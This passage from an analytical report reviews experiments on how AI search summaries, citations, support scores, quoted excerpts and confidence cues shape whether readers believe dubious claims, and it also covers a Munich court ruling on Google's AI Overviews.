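The shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which people underestimated the influence of AI summaries, also shows when that influence is strongest. The 278 participants imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. They rated each product from 1 to 5 after reading the seller's description, again after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other source. Each source had positive and negative versions, so the researchers could see what happened when the two disagreed.

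The summaries shifted people's feelings about a product by an average of 0.64 points toward the summary's view. In the researchers' statistical model, the shift was about 0.9 points when people read the summary before the reviews, but only 0.4 when they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same effect whether people read them first or second. Negative summaries had a much larger effect than positive ones. A negative summary that came first lowered ratings by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by about 0.3, perhaps partly because the seller's description had already given people a good impression.

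When the summary and the reviews disagreed, participants tended to side with the reviews, which suggests that readers can correct a bad summary if they read the original material. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." But Google and Amazon usually put the summary first, where it has the most influence, and many people may never reach the reviews.

The evidence that people failed to notice this influence is weaker than it first appears. Wang and colleagues compared how much each source changed a person's rating with how helpful the person said it was, but a source can be helpful without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a shopper reads a negative summary, lowers her rating, and then reads four negative reviews that convince her the summary was right. She may reasonably call the reviews more helpful, although her rating changed only after the summary. The analysis was also not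 part of the original research plan. Still, it shows that a summary can affect people who have a low opinion of it.

The summaries were also unusually one-sided, because the researchers took Amazon's actual summaries and reversed the judgments. For example, they changed "praise the camera's picture quality" to "raise concerns" about it. Real summaries are often more balanced, and a decision about a friend's garbage bags has lower stakes than one about a medical treatment.

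### When people pass the advice on

A claim may spread beyond an AI answer because people tell others what they have learned. When a friend passes it on as advice, the listener hears it from someone they know, which could complete the laundering. Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) records seven experiments on advice of this kind by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, with 10,462 participants. The results suggest that such advice may be less persuasive than one would expect.

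*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first four experiments. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. They read about the subject using either ChatGPT or Google search, then wrote advice for the friend. Those who used ChatGPT spent less time learning, put less thought into the advice and felt less that it was their own. Their advice was also shorter and more like everyone else's.

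ChatGPT and Google could have supplied different information, so the second experiment, with 1,979 people, gave everyone the same material. Half received it as linked websites and half as a single summary. Another experiment compared Google's ordinary results with its AI Overviews for advice about a healthier lifestyle. The differences remained in both experiments, and also when the summaries included links to websites.

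The researchers then asked 1,501 other people to judge the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. According to infoDOCKET (2025), these readers found the advice based on AI answers less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

This complicates the laundering view. The people judging the advice saw no AI label, but they still found it less convincing. One likely reason is that summaries leave out details. A friend who says to plant tomatoes after the last frost, in a spot that gets eight hours of sun, sounds better informed than one who says to choose a sunny spot. A summary can therefore remove both the signs that a claim is dubious and the details that would have made it persuasive.

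The judges in these experiments rated whole pieces of advice about a healthier lifestyle, though, rather than individual claims, and a weak piece of advice could still contain a false claim that people accepted. The writers were also strangers to the judges, and someone who hears the same advice from a friend or a doctor may pay less attention to how detailed it is. The writers earned a fixed payment regardless of the quality of their advice, so people with more at stake might do more with a summary.

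The results do support a different criticism of AI search. Shah and Bender worried that people who receive finished answers would get less practice at judging sources. Yun similarly said in an announcement from his university, NMSU, that ordinary search makes people compare sources and combine what they find, while an AI system does that work for them. The participants who used AI reported learning fewer new things, but the experiments didn't test whether they became worse at recognizing unreliable websites.

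### Original reviews against AI summaries

An experiment at the University of California, San Diego came close to testing laundering, because it compared AI summaries with the original texts. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, 70 people read either customer reviews of ordinary products or AI summaries of those reviews. They said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases after reading a positive summary, and in 52.3% after reading the original reviews.

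The gap of 31 percentage points may have little to do with trust in AI. Summaries can change the tone of a review, and when they do, the two groups are reading different claims. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, an earlier version of the same research, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) found that the summaries of reviews and news interviews differed in tone from the originals in about 22% of cases. Live Science reports 26.5% for the later version. Some summaries also concentrated on the beginning of the text. If a customer started with praise and ended with complaints, such a summary could make the product sound better than the customer thought it was.

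But these changes did not consistently favor the product. In the earlier version, three of the four models made reviews more positive about as often as they made them more negative, and the fourth made them more negative more than twice as often as more positive. So ordinary changes in tone can't easily explain why people would be so much more willing to buy. The researchers may have used summaries that were more positive than usual, or people may have responded to a short, confident text with fewer distracting complaints. The study also had few participants.

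The 60% hallucination rate in Live Science's headline appears to come from a separate task, not from the product summaries. Alessa and colleagues asked models whether news reports were true, including reports of events after the models' training ended. They counted an answer as correct only if the model accepted the true version of a report and rejected the false one.

This experiment compared summaries with originals, but the originals were customer reviews, which many shoppers trust. Participants in the experiment by Wang and colleagues ranked customer reviews above AI summaries. Readers therefore had little reason to discount the originals, and summarizing them could remove little doubt.

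### The missing comparison

None of these experiments measured belief in the same dubious claim both at its source and in an AI summary, so they leave the central effect in the laundering view untested. They do offer clues about its two parts, borrowed credibility and lost cues.

Claims seem to gain little credibility from being repeated by an AI. Li and Aral found that an AI label made almost no difference to trust in the same text, and Spearing and colleagues found that ChatGPT was about as influential as an unknown human author. If readers of the forum claim in the worked example gave the AI no extra credit, their belief would rise from 24% to 33% instead of 69%. Laundering would then account for about 10 percentage points instead of 45, all of it from lost cues. Earlier research on articles passed through several parties had suggested that credibility borrowed from the last party would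 matter most, at least for casual readers.

The summarizer could still make people more likely to believe a claim. People may trust Google's name or the top position on its page, which these experiments either held constant or tested only with websites nobody had heard of. Both experiments also made the AI label hard to miss, but someone glancing at an Overview may not realize that an AI wrote it.

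The effect of losing cues about a source depends on how much readers would have doubted the original. In persuasion research, the amount people discount a claim because of its source varies widely, from almost nothing for advertisements to a clear amount for plausible headlines from distrusted sites. A reader who would have believed the forum loses no protection when an AI answer repeats its claim. A reader who would have dismissed the forum may find the claim in the summary about as convincing as one from a stranger, even if they say they don't trust AI.

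## Whether citations let readers judge the source

A link can restore the source cues that a summary leaves out, but only for readers who use it. Before a citation can make someone doubt a claim as they would have at its source, four things have to happen:

1. The reader notices that the claim has a citation.
2. The reader recognizes the source by name or opens the page.
3. The reader works out how far to trust the source.
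4. The reader changes their mind about the claim that came from it, without also rejecting sound claims from elsewhere in the answer.

Someone who saw the glue answer would have had to notice the link, recognize Reddit or open the thread, realize the commenter was joking, and reject the glue while keeping the tip about mixing cheese into the sauce.

### How often people open the sources

Whether people notice a citation depends partly on their device. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that in spring 2025, AI Overviews highlighted up to three sources beside the text in a desktop browser, but on a phone they might show none until the reader tapped "Show more".

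Researchers at the Pew Research Center recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults throughout March 2025. About 18% of the group's 68,879 Google searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no Overview.

The 1% figure may be slightly too low. Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three links, and they collected the Overviews in April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some links may have changed. The figure also covers all kinds of searches, so it doesn't measure how often people check an answer about their medication.

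Most people didn't open a source on pages without an Overview either, but ordinary results at least show each website's name next to its own extract.

A field experiment rules out the alternative explanation that people click less on pages with Overviews because those searches are easier to settle. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, gave participants a browser extension that hid Overviews for a randomly chosen group for two weeks. The other results moved up to fill the space, and over 95% of people noticed no change or weren't sure.

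For searches that triggered an Overview, people made 0.61 clicks to outside websites per search when the extension hid the Overview and 0.38 when they could see it, a drop of 38%. The share of searches with no outside clicks rose from 54% to 72%. These counts include clicks on the Overview's own links, so the citations didn't make up for the visits the Overviews prevented.

When an Overview appeared at the top of the page, clicks on the first ordinary result fell by almost half, from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, the sources in the first few results were more credible on average than those in the Overviews, so readers were skipping some of the better sources on the page.

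In the earlier worked example, belief in a claim was 24% when it appeared on a forum and 69% when it appeared in a summary. Suppose the summary links to the forum, and belief returns to 24% for everyone who opens the link. If 1% of readers open it, average belief falls by less than half a percentage point. The link would do more harm than good if it made the claim seem even half a point more likely to everyone else. Readers who recognize the forum's name without clicking would add to the benefit, but click records don't include them.

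### Trust in answers with random links

A link may well reassure people who never open it. To test this, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten of their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some people got links that a web search had found for the answer, and others got random links left over from earlier participants' questions. Each citation was a number in brackets, and its web address appeared only when someone held the mouse over it.

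Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so one citation raised trust about as much as five. Ding and colleagues have only weak evidence for their claim that even random citations raise trust. Relevant citations raised it by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13, and they didn't test whether the 0.13 gain could be due to chance. The only random-citation answers they compared with uncited answers were those that people had checked, and they found no significant difference.

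The 0.27-point gap between relevant and random links is puzzling. Both kinds of link looked like the same bracketed number until someone held the mouse over them, so they could make a difference only to people who did. People checked links in about 10% of the answers that had them. If they checked equally often in both groups, the checked answers would have had to differ by about 2.7 points to produce the overall gap. Checked answers with random links averaged 7.55, so those with relevant links would have needed an average above 10, the top of the scale.

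The researchers checked whether one bad link lowered a person's trust in later answers and found no drop. Chance differences between the groups probably explain much of the gap, especially since the researchers analyzed each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people. If so, relevant and random links may have reassured people who didn't check them by about the same amount, between 0.13 and 0.39 points. That would fit Li and Aral's finding that one faulty link in an answer hardly affected trust.

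### Whether checking leads to distrust

People in this experiment gave lower trust ratings to answers whose links they had checked. Ding and colleagues had predicted this from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means not monitoring them. A customer who trusts a mechanic doesn't stand over the car during the repair. On this account, people check an answer because they already doubt it.

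The experiment can't confirm that order, because people could look at the links before they gave their rating. Seeing a web address might have lowered their trust, or warier people may both check more and trust less.

Agarwal and Sen provide some evidence that attitudes come before checking. They asked participants about AI before the experiment began, so the clicks they measured couldn't have caused those attitudes. With Overviews visible, people who trusted AI-generated information made about 0.10 fewer clicks per search than other participants, and people comfortable with AI tools made 0.14 fewer. Both gaps almost disappeared when the extension hid the Overviews, although the change was statistically significant only for comfort. If this pattern holds generally, the readers most likely to believe an Overview are also the least likely to open its sources.

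### When links helped people catch mistakes

The best evidence for links comes from an experiment on overreliance, or following an AI answer when it is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 Americans eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil (it doesn't). The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a test group had answered correctly.

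For each question, participants saw an answer from an invented assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both, or neither. The researchers asked participants not to search the web themselves.

| How often people gave the same answer as Theta | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Theta wrong, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Theta wrong, with explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |
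| Theta right, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Theta right, with explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |

Links made people less likely to follow Theta when it was wrong and more likely to follow it when it was right. Few warnings or labels have both effects. But most real AI answers include an explanation, and people who saw both an explanation and links still followed the wrong answer about three-quarters of the time.

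Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, even people who clicked gave the correct answer only 37% of the time. The rate was 24% for those who had links but didn't click and about 20% for those without links. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so these figures may overstate the effect of clicking.

In this experiment, readers couldn't tell which answers were worth checking, although the defense of disclosure assumes they can. They clicked on links for about 27% of Theta's correct answers and 25% of its wrong ones. The test was hard because it used questions whose wrong answers tend to sound plausible, but those are the answers readers most need to check.

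The same experiment suggests that reading the linked pages can make people distrust an answer. Kim and colleagues asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well Theta had justified each answer. People who clicked gave lower ratings than those who didn't, by 0.25 points when Theta was right and 0.79 when it was wrong. People clicked about equally often in both cases, so if they had clicked only because they were already doubtful, the two gaps should have been similar.

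### Why the two experiments differ

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Links made answers look better in both. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, people rated its justification 3.90 with links and 2.81 without, but they followed the answer less often when it had links. Ding and colleagues measured only how much people said they trusted an answer, so they couldn't have detected any improvement in people's decisions.

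How often people checked also varied enormously with what they were doing:

| Situation | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday Google searches (Chapekis and colleagues) | Clicking one of the first three links in an Overview | About 1% of visits |
| Rating answers to one's own questions (Ding and colleagues) | Holding the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers |
| Answering set questions online (Kim and colleagues) | Clicking a link | 25.8% of answers |
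| Answering set questions on a video call with researchers (Kim and colleagues) | Checking a source | 63.8% of answers |

The last row comes from a smaller study in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant at first accepted its answer, then found the mistake by checking the sources.

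Differences in the task probably help explain why people checked more in some experiments than in others. Payment doesn't, because the participants who rated their own answers and those who answered questions online all received a fixed amount, whether or not they were careful. Theta's users had to find the one correct answer and could check it only through the links. Someone typing a question into Google at home has no such instructions. That person may have more at stake than a participant in an experiment, but will often have less reason to think the answer might be wrong.

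The links also differed in quality. Theta's links were real and relevant, and the pages were mostly accurate, so a person who opened one could often find the correct answer. A person who opened a random link would not find it. The links in real AI answers fall somewhere in between, since the cited pages often don't support the claims.

### When the page agrees with the summary

Theta's wrong answers were plain errors, which the linked pages could contradict. Laundering is harder to catch because the linked page matches the summary. A reader who opened the Reddit thread would have found the glue advice there, much as it appeared in the Overview. The link could help only if the reader trusted the thread less than the Overview.

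Judging the source was easy for a joke about glue, but it would be much harder for one of the Chinese promotion network's paid buying guides. The headline experiments by Dias and colleagues suggest that seeing the publisher's name may not help much. A reader who opens a link only to check that the claim is there will find it, and may become more confident in it.

Many of Theta's users trusted the links over its answers. One wrote, "I trusted the information in the links more than I trusted Theta's answer", and 45 participants reported going against Theta when the links contradicted it. Trusting the links made sense in the experiment, where they were accurate, but it would also lead people to believe a page of invented statistics. Kim and colleagues warn that junk sources might make an answer look more trustworthy. Their result is good evidence that links can expose an AI's own mistakes, but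 it doesn't show that links make readers discount a bad source.

### The same argument in court

The Munich case brought by two publishers also depended partly on the legal question of whether it is enough that readers can check. The judges held Google liable on 28 May 2026. According to their judgment, LG München I (2026), the false Overviews appeared when someone searched for a publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. One Overview began with "Yes", listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers not to pay.

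The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about a different company. That article didn't mention the publishers, and none of the linked pages connected them with that company. A reader who opened the article would have found a genuine warning from lawyers and would have had to notice that it was about someone else.

Google relied on users' caution and also argued that the links showed sensible users that the text was based on other people's pages. The court accepted that users might be able to check the text and might know that they should, but held that a publisher is still liable for a false statement that readers could disprove with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page.

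The judges also reasoned that users would usually have no reason to check the Overview, because it was complete and understandable without the links and its text gave no hint that it might be unreliable. Google's help page warns of mistakes, but a reader of the Overview wouldn't see that warning. The court added that if everyone regarded Overviews as unreliable and opened every link, the feature would lose much of its usefulness. These are legal judgments about a reasonable user, not measurements, but they fit the evidence that people rarely click.

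Google still argues that "people can dig deeper and verify", in a response quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The ruling is a temporary injunction from a regional court, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* (2026) lists it as in force, and So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026) reported on 15 June that Google was set to appeal.

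The case concerned an error the AI introduced, so it doesn't settle who is liable for a laundered claim. LG München I gave two main reasons for treating the Overviews as Google's own statements. Google's system had organized and worded the material itself, and it had made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Only the first reason would apply to an Overview that accurately repeated a false accusation from a forum. The court also noted that the publishers couldn't sue the linked websites, because those sites had never made the claim. A company harmed by a laundered accusation could at least sue the person who posted it, if it could find them.

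## Ways to show or preserve source quality in a summary

A link leaves readers to find and judge the source themselves, and few do. A summarizer can instead put information about the source in the answer. Provenance displays are parts of an interface that show where a claim came from or how well supported it is. Different displays show who made the claim, how reliable that source is, how much independent support the claim has, or the model's confidence in it. These can conflict, since a model may have high confidence in a claim that came from a single forum post.

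### One forum claim, shown four ways

Suppose an anonymous forum user writes that a cup of Earl Grey at bedtime stopped his brother's leg cramps, and no other website supports the idea. A summarizer could present this invented claim in four ways:

| Design | What the reader sees | What the reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| No source | "A cup of Earl Grey at bedtime stops leg cramps." | Only that the assistant repeats the claim |
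| Bare link | The same sentence with a small link icon | That some page may mention the claim, but nothing about its quality without opening it |
| Attribution in the sentence | "One anonymous forum user writes that Earl Grey at bedtime stopped his brother's leg cramps." | Who made the claim, and that it rests on one person's story |
| Support score | The first sentence, followed by "Support: 1 out of 100" | That software found almost no backing, but not who made the claim or why the backing is thin |

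The attribution restores most of the lost source cues without requiring readers to click. They still have to judge how reliable the source is, which is easy for a forum post but would be hard for an unfamiliar health website. Casual readers may also rely on the assistant's reputation even when it names the source, as the older experiment with news portals suggests.

The support score is easier for readers to use because they don't have to judge how reliable forums are. But a low score could mean that the claim is false, that it is new, or that nobody has bothered to write about it. None of the experiments below tested an attribution like the one in the table, so its advantages are inferred from research on source cues.

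### Lower trust or better judgment

Suppose the same answer also includes a sound tip from a hospital, and readers rate from 0 to 100 how likely each tip is to be true. A useful display should widen the gap between the two ratings, which is the readers' truth discernment. The ratings below are invented:

| Display | Hospital's sound tip | Forum's false tip | Average trust | Truth discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
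| No source | 70 | 60 | 65 | 10 |
| Bare links | 74 | 64 | 69 | 10 |
| General warning that AI makes mistakes | 55 | 45 | 50 | 10 |
| Attribution in each sentence | 75 | 35 | 55 | 40 |
| Accurate support scores | 80 | 26 | 53 | 54 |

The general warning lowers trust the most but leaves readers no better at telling the tips apart. If people who read the forum thread itself would have rated the tip at 35, the warning cuts laundering from 25 points to 10. It also lowers the rating of the hospital's advice by 15 points. A study that measured only trust would make the warning look like the strongest protection.

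*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports a real case of this problem. In the study, 400 people answered difficult questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which could be good or bad, and answered again. Some also saw a warning to verify the advice, some saw uncertain words highlighted, and some got hints instead of a direct answer.

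These designs made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally less likely to follow good advice too. Only the warning made people better at choosing when to follow the advice, and only on the law school questions. Participants also tended to gain more confidence when they made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the AI.

### Scoring how much support a claim has

Another trial tested a display designed to improve truth discernment. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, call their measure provenance density. Software calculates it in five steps:

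1. A language model splits the answer into separate factual claims.
2. The software searches the web for each claim and takes the top three results.
3. Each result gets a weight, which is the website's reputation multiplied by the cube of the share of the claim's key words that appear in the search extract. Reputation is 1 for sites such as government pages, universities, Wikipedia and major news outlets, 0.1 for sites such as Reddit and Quora, and 0.5 for everything else.
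4. The software adds up the weights for each claim, raises each total to the power of 1.2, and adds the results for all the claims. It then divides by 5 and applies the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a function that keeps the score below 1.
5. The model answers the same question five times, and the software checks each of the ten possible pairs of answers for contradictions. It multiplies the score by the share of pairs that don't contradict each other.

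In symbols:

score = share of consistent pairs × tanh[(1/5) × sum over claims of (sum of source weights)^1.2]

Cubing the share of matching words gives a page with half of the key words only an eighth of the weight. Suppose an answer makes three claims, and two reputable sites match each one perfectly. The weights for each claim add up to 2, and 2^1.2 is about 2.3, so the three claims total 6.9. Dividing by 5 gives 1.38, and the hyperbolic tangent of that is 0.88. If four of the ten pairs of answers contradict each other, the score falls to 0.53. The Earl Grey claim would score about 0.01 if the forum post were the only match.

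In the trial, 81 people each read three short texts, about silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some texts were accurate, and others contained plausible but made-up details, such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China. Each person saw one text with no label, one with a "Made with AI" banner, and one with a panel that showed the level of support, the number of verified claims and the names of sources. They rated each text from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

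| Display | False texts | True texts | Truth discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Provenance density | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

Without a label, people could not reliably tell true texts from false ones. The panel produced by far the biggest gap in belief between true and false texts, by raising belief in the true ones as well as lowering belief in the false ones.

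The comparison between the banner and no label is much less certain, because the topics of the true and false texts differed between the two displays. The only true text that people saw without a label was about quantum computing, and the false ones were about silk and matcha. With the banner, these topics were reversed. If people found texts about quantum computing one point less believable, correcting for this would change the two gaps to +0.50 and +0.66, and the banner would have made almost no difference. The same correction would slightly increase the gap for the panel, so topic alone can't explain its success.

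### A perfect score in the trial, a poor one in practice

Zhang and colleagues assigned the scores shown in the trial's panel instead of using the ones the software calculates. They gave every true text a high score and every false text a score near zero, to test whether people would use a correct signal. People did, but they might have responded just as well to a label that read "true" or "false". The researchers describe the result as an upper limit on what the display could achieve.

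They tested the real score separately on 200 answers from GPT-4o-mini, 41 of which another model judged to be false. A randomly chosen false answer scored lower than a randomly chosen true one about 53.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Web support on its own did slightly worse than chance, at 47%, partly because many web pages support popular misconceptions. The check for contradictions between repeated answers did best, at 60%.

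The formula also has weaknesses that matter for laundering. It adds up support across claims instead of averaging it, so a false claim with no support doesn't reduce the web part of the score. A recipe with five sound tips and one about glue would score as well as the same recipe without the glue tip. Longer answers also tend to score higher. An answer with a single claim can't score above about 0.63, below the researchers' 0.7 threshold for high trust, even if all three search results are reputable and match perfectly.

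Length may also explain another of their findings. Answers about established knowledge scored 0.79 on average, and answers about recent events scored 0.64. Zhang and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that the score reflects how settled a subject is, but the answers about established knowledge were also longer, averaging 98 words compared with 54.

The score also doesn't measure independent support. If three health blogs copied the Earl Grey claim from the forum, their weights would add up to 1.5 and the score would rise from 0.01 to 0.31 without any new evidence. The key words are mostly names, because the software picks out capitalized words. A page that praised Earl Grey without mentioning cramps could therefore count as full support, and so could an article that debunked the claim.

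Software could probably fix some of these problems by scoring each claim separately, checking whether a page supports or rejects it, and counting copies as one source. But the score already takes 17 to 26 seconds to calculate, which is too long for someone waiting for a chatbot's reply. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating it in the background.

A simpler option is to show how many sources are behind each citation. ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) reports this recommendation from Shir Weinbrand, who analyzed more than 17,000 Google results in Australia. Overviews explained political issues more fully, but often without prominent links in the text. A count would help readers notice when an answer relies on one page, but it would mislead them about claims like the Chinese network's bicycle rankings, where dozens of references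 came largely from one campaign.

### Showing the source's own words

A summary can also preserve source quality by quoting the passage it relies on. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how well this helps people check an AI's work. They showed 162 participants answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third read a language model's explanation of the answer.

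| Help provided | Seconds per judgment | Judgments correct | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 91% | About 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 84% | About 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 98% | About 60% |

The last two columns follow from the two before them, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. They are much more informative than overall accuracy, which did not differ significantly between the groups. People who read the model's explanation accepted nearly all the answers, including most of the wrong ones. People given the paragraphs were more suspicious of answers, right or wrong, than people given the full article, but they told the two apart about as well and took less time.

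The test put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers asked the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. An assistant that gave the case for and against an answer might do better. Paragraphs also have limits, since people may need the whole article to check an answer that combines several parts of it. On lists and summaries, accuracy was somewhat lower with the paragraphs than with the full article, though the difference could be due to chance.

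An excerpt helps against laundering mainly by restoring the source's hedges, tone and style. An excerpt from the Reddit thread would have shown readers the remark about "a little unique flavor" next to the tip about glue. But Irons and colleagues asked people whether an answer matched its source, not whether the source was credible. The forum post about Earl Grey would match its summary perfectly, so readers would also need to see that the information came from a forum.

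### Highlighting what the model is unsure about

Another group of designs displays the model's confidence. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) first measured how much people need such help. They asked 90 people to choose the better of two SUVs for a delivery business, based on the ratio of cargo space to length. Some used ordinary search, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5.

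People using the AI tool took about half as long as those using ordinary search, and on four easy comparisons both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time. The fifth comparison included the Toyota 4Runner, whose cargo space the tool tended to get wrong. Only 47% of the AI group chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search group. Yet the two groups rated their results as equally reliable.

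In a second experiment, 120 people used a similar tool built on the older GPT-3. For some, the tool highlighted numbers in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. For others, it also highlighted more probable numbers in green. On the difficult comparison, 26% chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red only, and 58% with both colors.

The color highlighting worked because it led people to ask follow-up questions. Among people who began the difficult comparison with one complex question, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a follow-up, compared with at most 2 of 19 without highlighting. On an easy comparison, where the first answer was usually right, only 5 of 24 with highlighting did so. Highlighting therefore helped people decide when to check, which bare links had not done in the experiment with the invented assistant Theta.

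### Why highlighting only lowered trust elsewhere

Li and Aral found that highlighting reduced people's trust in AI answers and their willingness to share them. People who saw highlighting also clicked less and spent less time on the answers than those who saw plain ones. Three differences between the experiments probably explain most of the apparent contradiction between their results.

Li and Aral measured what people thought of an answer, while Spatharioti and colleagues mainly measured whether people made the right choice. Their findings on trust are largely compatible. In the SUV experiment, average reliability ratings fell from 4.1 to 3.8 out of 5 with red highlighting alone. That drop was larger relative to the scale than the one Li and Aral found, but the SUV experiment was too small to rule out chance. Trust can fall a little while decisions improve a lot, as long as people doubt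 the information that deserves it.

The SUV experiment also made the highlighting unusually accurate and checking unusually useful. The researchers chose a comparison on which the model was often wrong and unsure, and they gave the tool the correct measurements for answering follow-up questions, so someone who noticed a red number could get the right answer by asking again. In Li and Aral's experiment, by contrast, a statement highlighted in orange could still be true.

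The participants also had different tasks. A person choosing an SUV needs the correct number, while a person rating an answer about gun control can just give it a lower score. The experiment by Bo and colleagues supports this explanation. They deliberately picked questions that people couldn't look up, and highlighting had the least effect of their three designs. Marking a doubtful passage seems to help most when readers can easily do something about it.

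None of this would necessarily expose a dubious source. The red numbers reflected the probability the model assigned to its own words, and a model that copies a claim from a forum may assign those words a high probability. Highlighting based on the model's confidence is therefore better suited to catching plain errors than laundered claims.

### Putting doubt into words

An assistant can also express uncertainty in a sentence. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an AI search engine that was wrong half the time, and they could also use any other source. For some people, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw an impersonal phrase instead, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

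The first-person hedges reduced how often people agreed with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% of questions, and raised their accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. The impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. People who had no AI got 74.2% of questions right, so the first-person hedges mostly undid the harm from an assistant that was wrong half the time.

The researchers had added hedges at random to right and wrong answers, so a hedge gave no information about which answers were wrong and could help only by making people more careful. When the AI used a first-person hedge, 34% of people reported searching the web, compared with 23% when it didn't hedge. When the AI's answer was wrong, people's accuracy was 52% with a hedge and 44% without one. When the AI's answer was right, hedging lowered their accuracy only from 92% to 89%. This breakdown was exploratory, but it suggests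 that even randomly placed hedges can improve judgment if readers respond by checking. Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers should help more.

However, people who saw the first-person hedges were less willing to use the system in future. A company might therefore prefer the impersonal wording, which did not have this effect but did less to prevent mistakes.

In the later experiment with Theta, Kim and colleagues found that people followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contained an inconsistency. They suggest that software could detect and highlight inconsistencies. This would help when an answer merged two conflicting pages, but not when every page repeated the same false claim.

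### What people think "confidence" means

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs in a larger experiment. In June 2025, 5,151 American AI users each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about a physics calculation, the dose of a blood pressure drug or how to care for a snake plant. The answer was right or wrong. Some people saw only the answer, while others also saw a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, or icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree".

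People were poor at spotting the wrong answers, even though some were dangerous. One gave a maximum daily dose of 7,400 milligrams, three times the highest dose in the correct version. On a five-point scale, people shown a confidence indicator rated right answers only about 0.15 points more accurate than wrong ones. Changing the indicator from low to high confidence raised ratings by about the same amount. The researchers had assigned confidence levels regardless of whether the answer was right, and they found no sign that correctness changed the effect. A high-confidence label therefore seems to mislead people about wrong answers about as much as it helps them with right ones.

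The indicators stopped affecting trust once people learned whether the answer was right. By then people no longer needed them, so this is hardly a failure. A better test would have been whether the indicators helped people decide what to do before they knew. The source icons had little chance to help, because people saw only a screenshot and couldn't open the sources. Even so, people trusted answers with source icons slightly more than answers with percentages.

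Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest that confidence labels are hard to use partly because people interpret them differently. Some thought 85% meant the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer matched its source. One thought a very confident AI must already have double-checked its answer. The last two interpretations could make laundering worse. If the Earl Grey claim carried a "95% confident" label because the summary matched the forum post, a reader might conclude that someone had checked whether the remedy worked.

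Most of the people interviewed wanted evidence along with a rating. They preferred an excerpt attached to each claim because it showed "exactly which part was taken from the source". They admitted that they might not follow a link when in a hurry.

### When a rating becomes an authority

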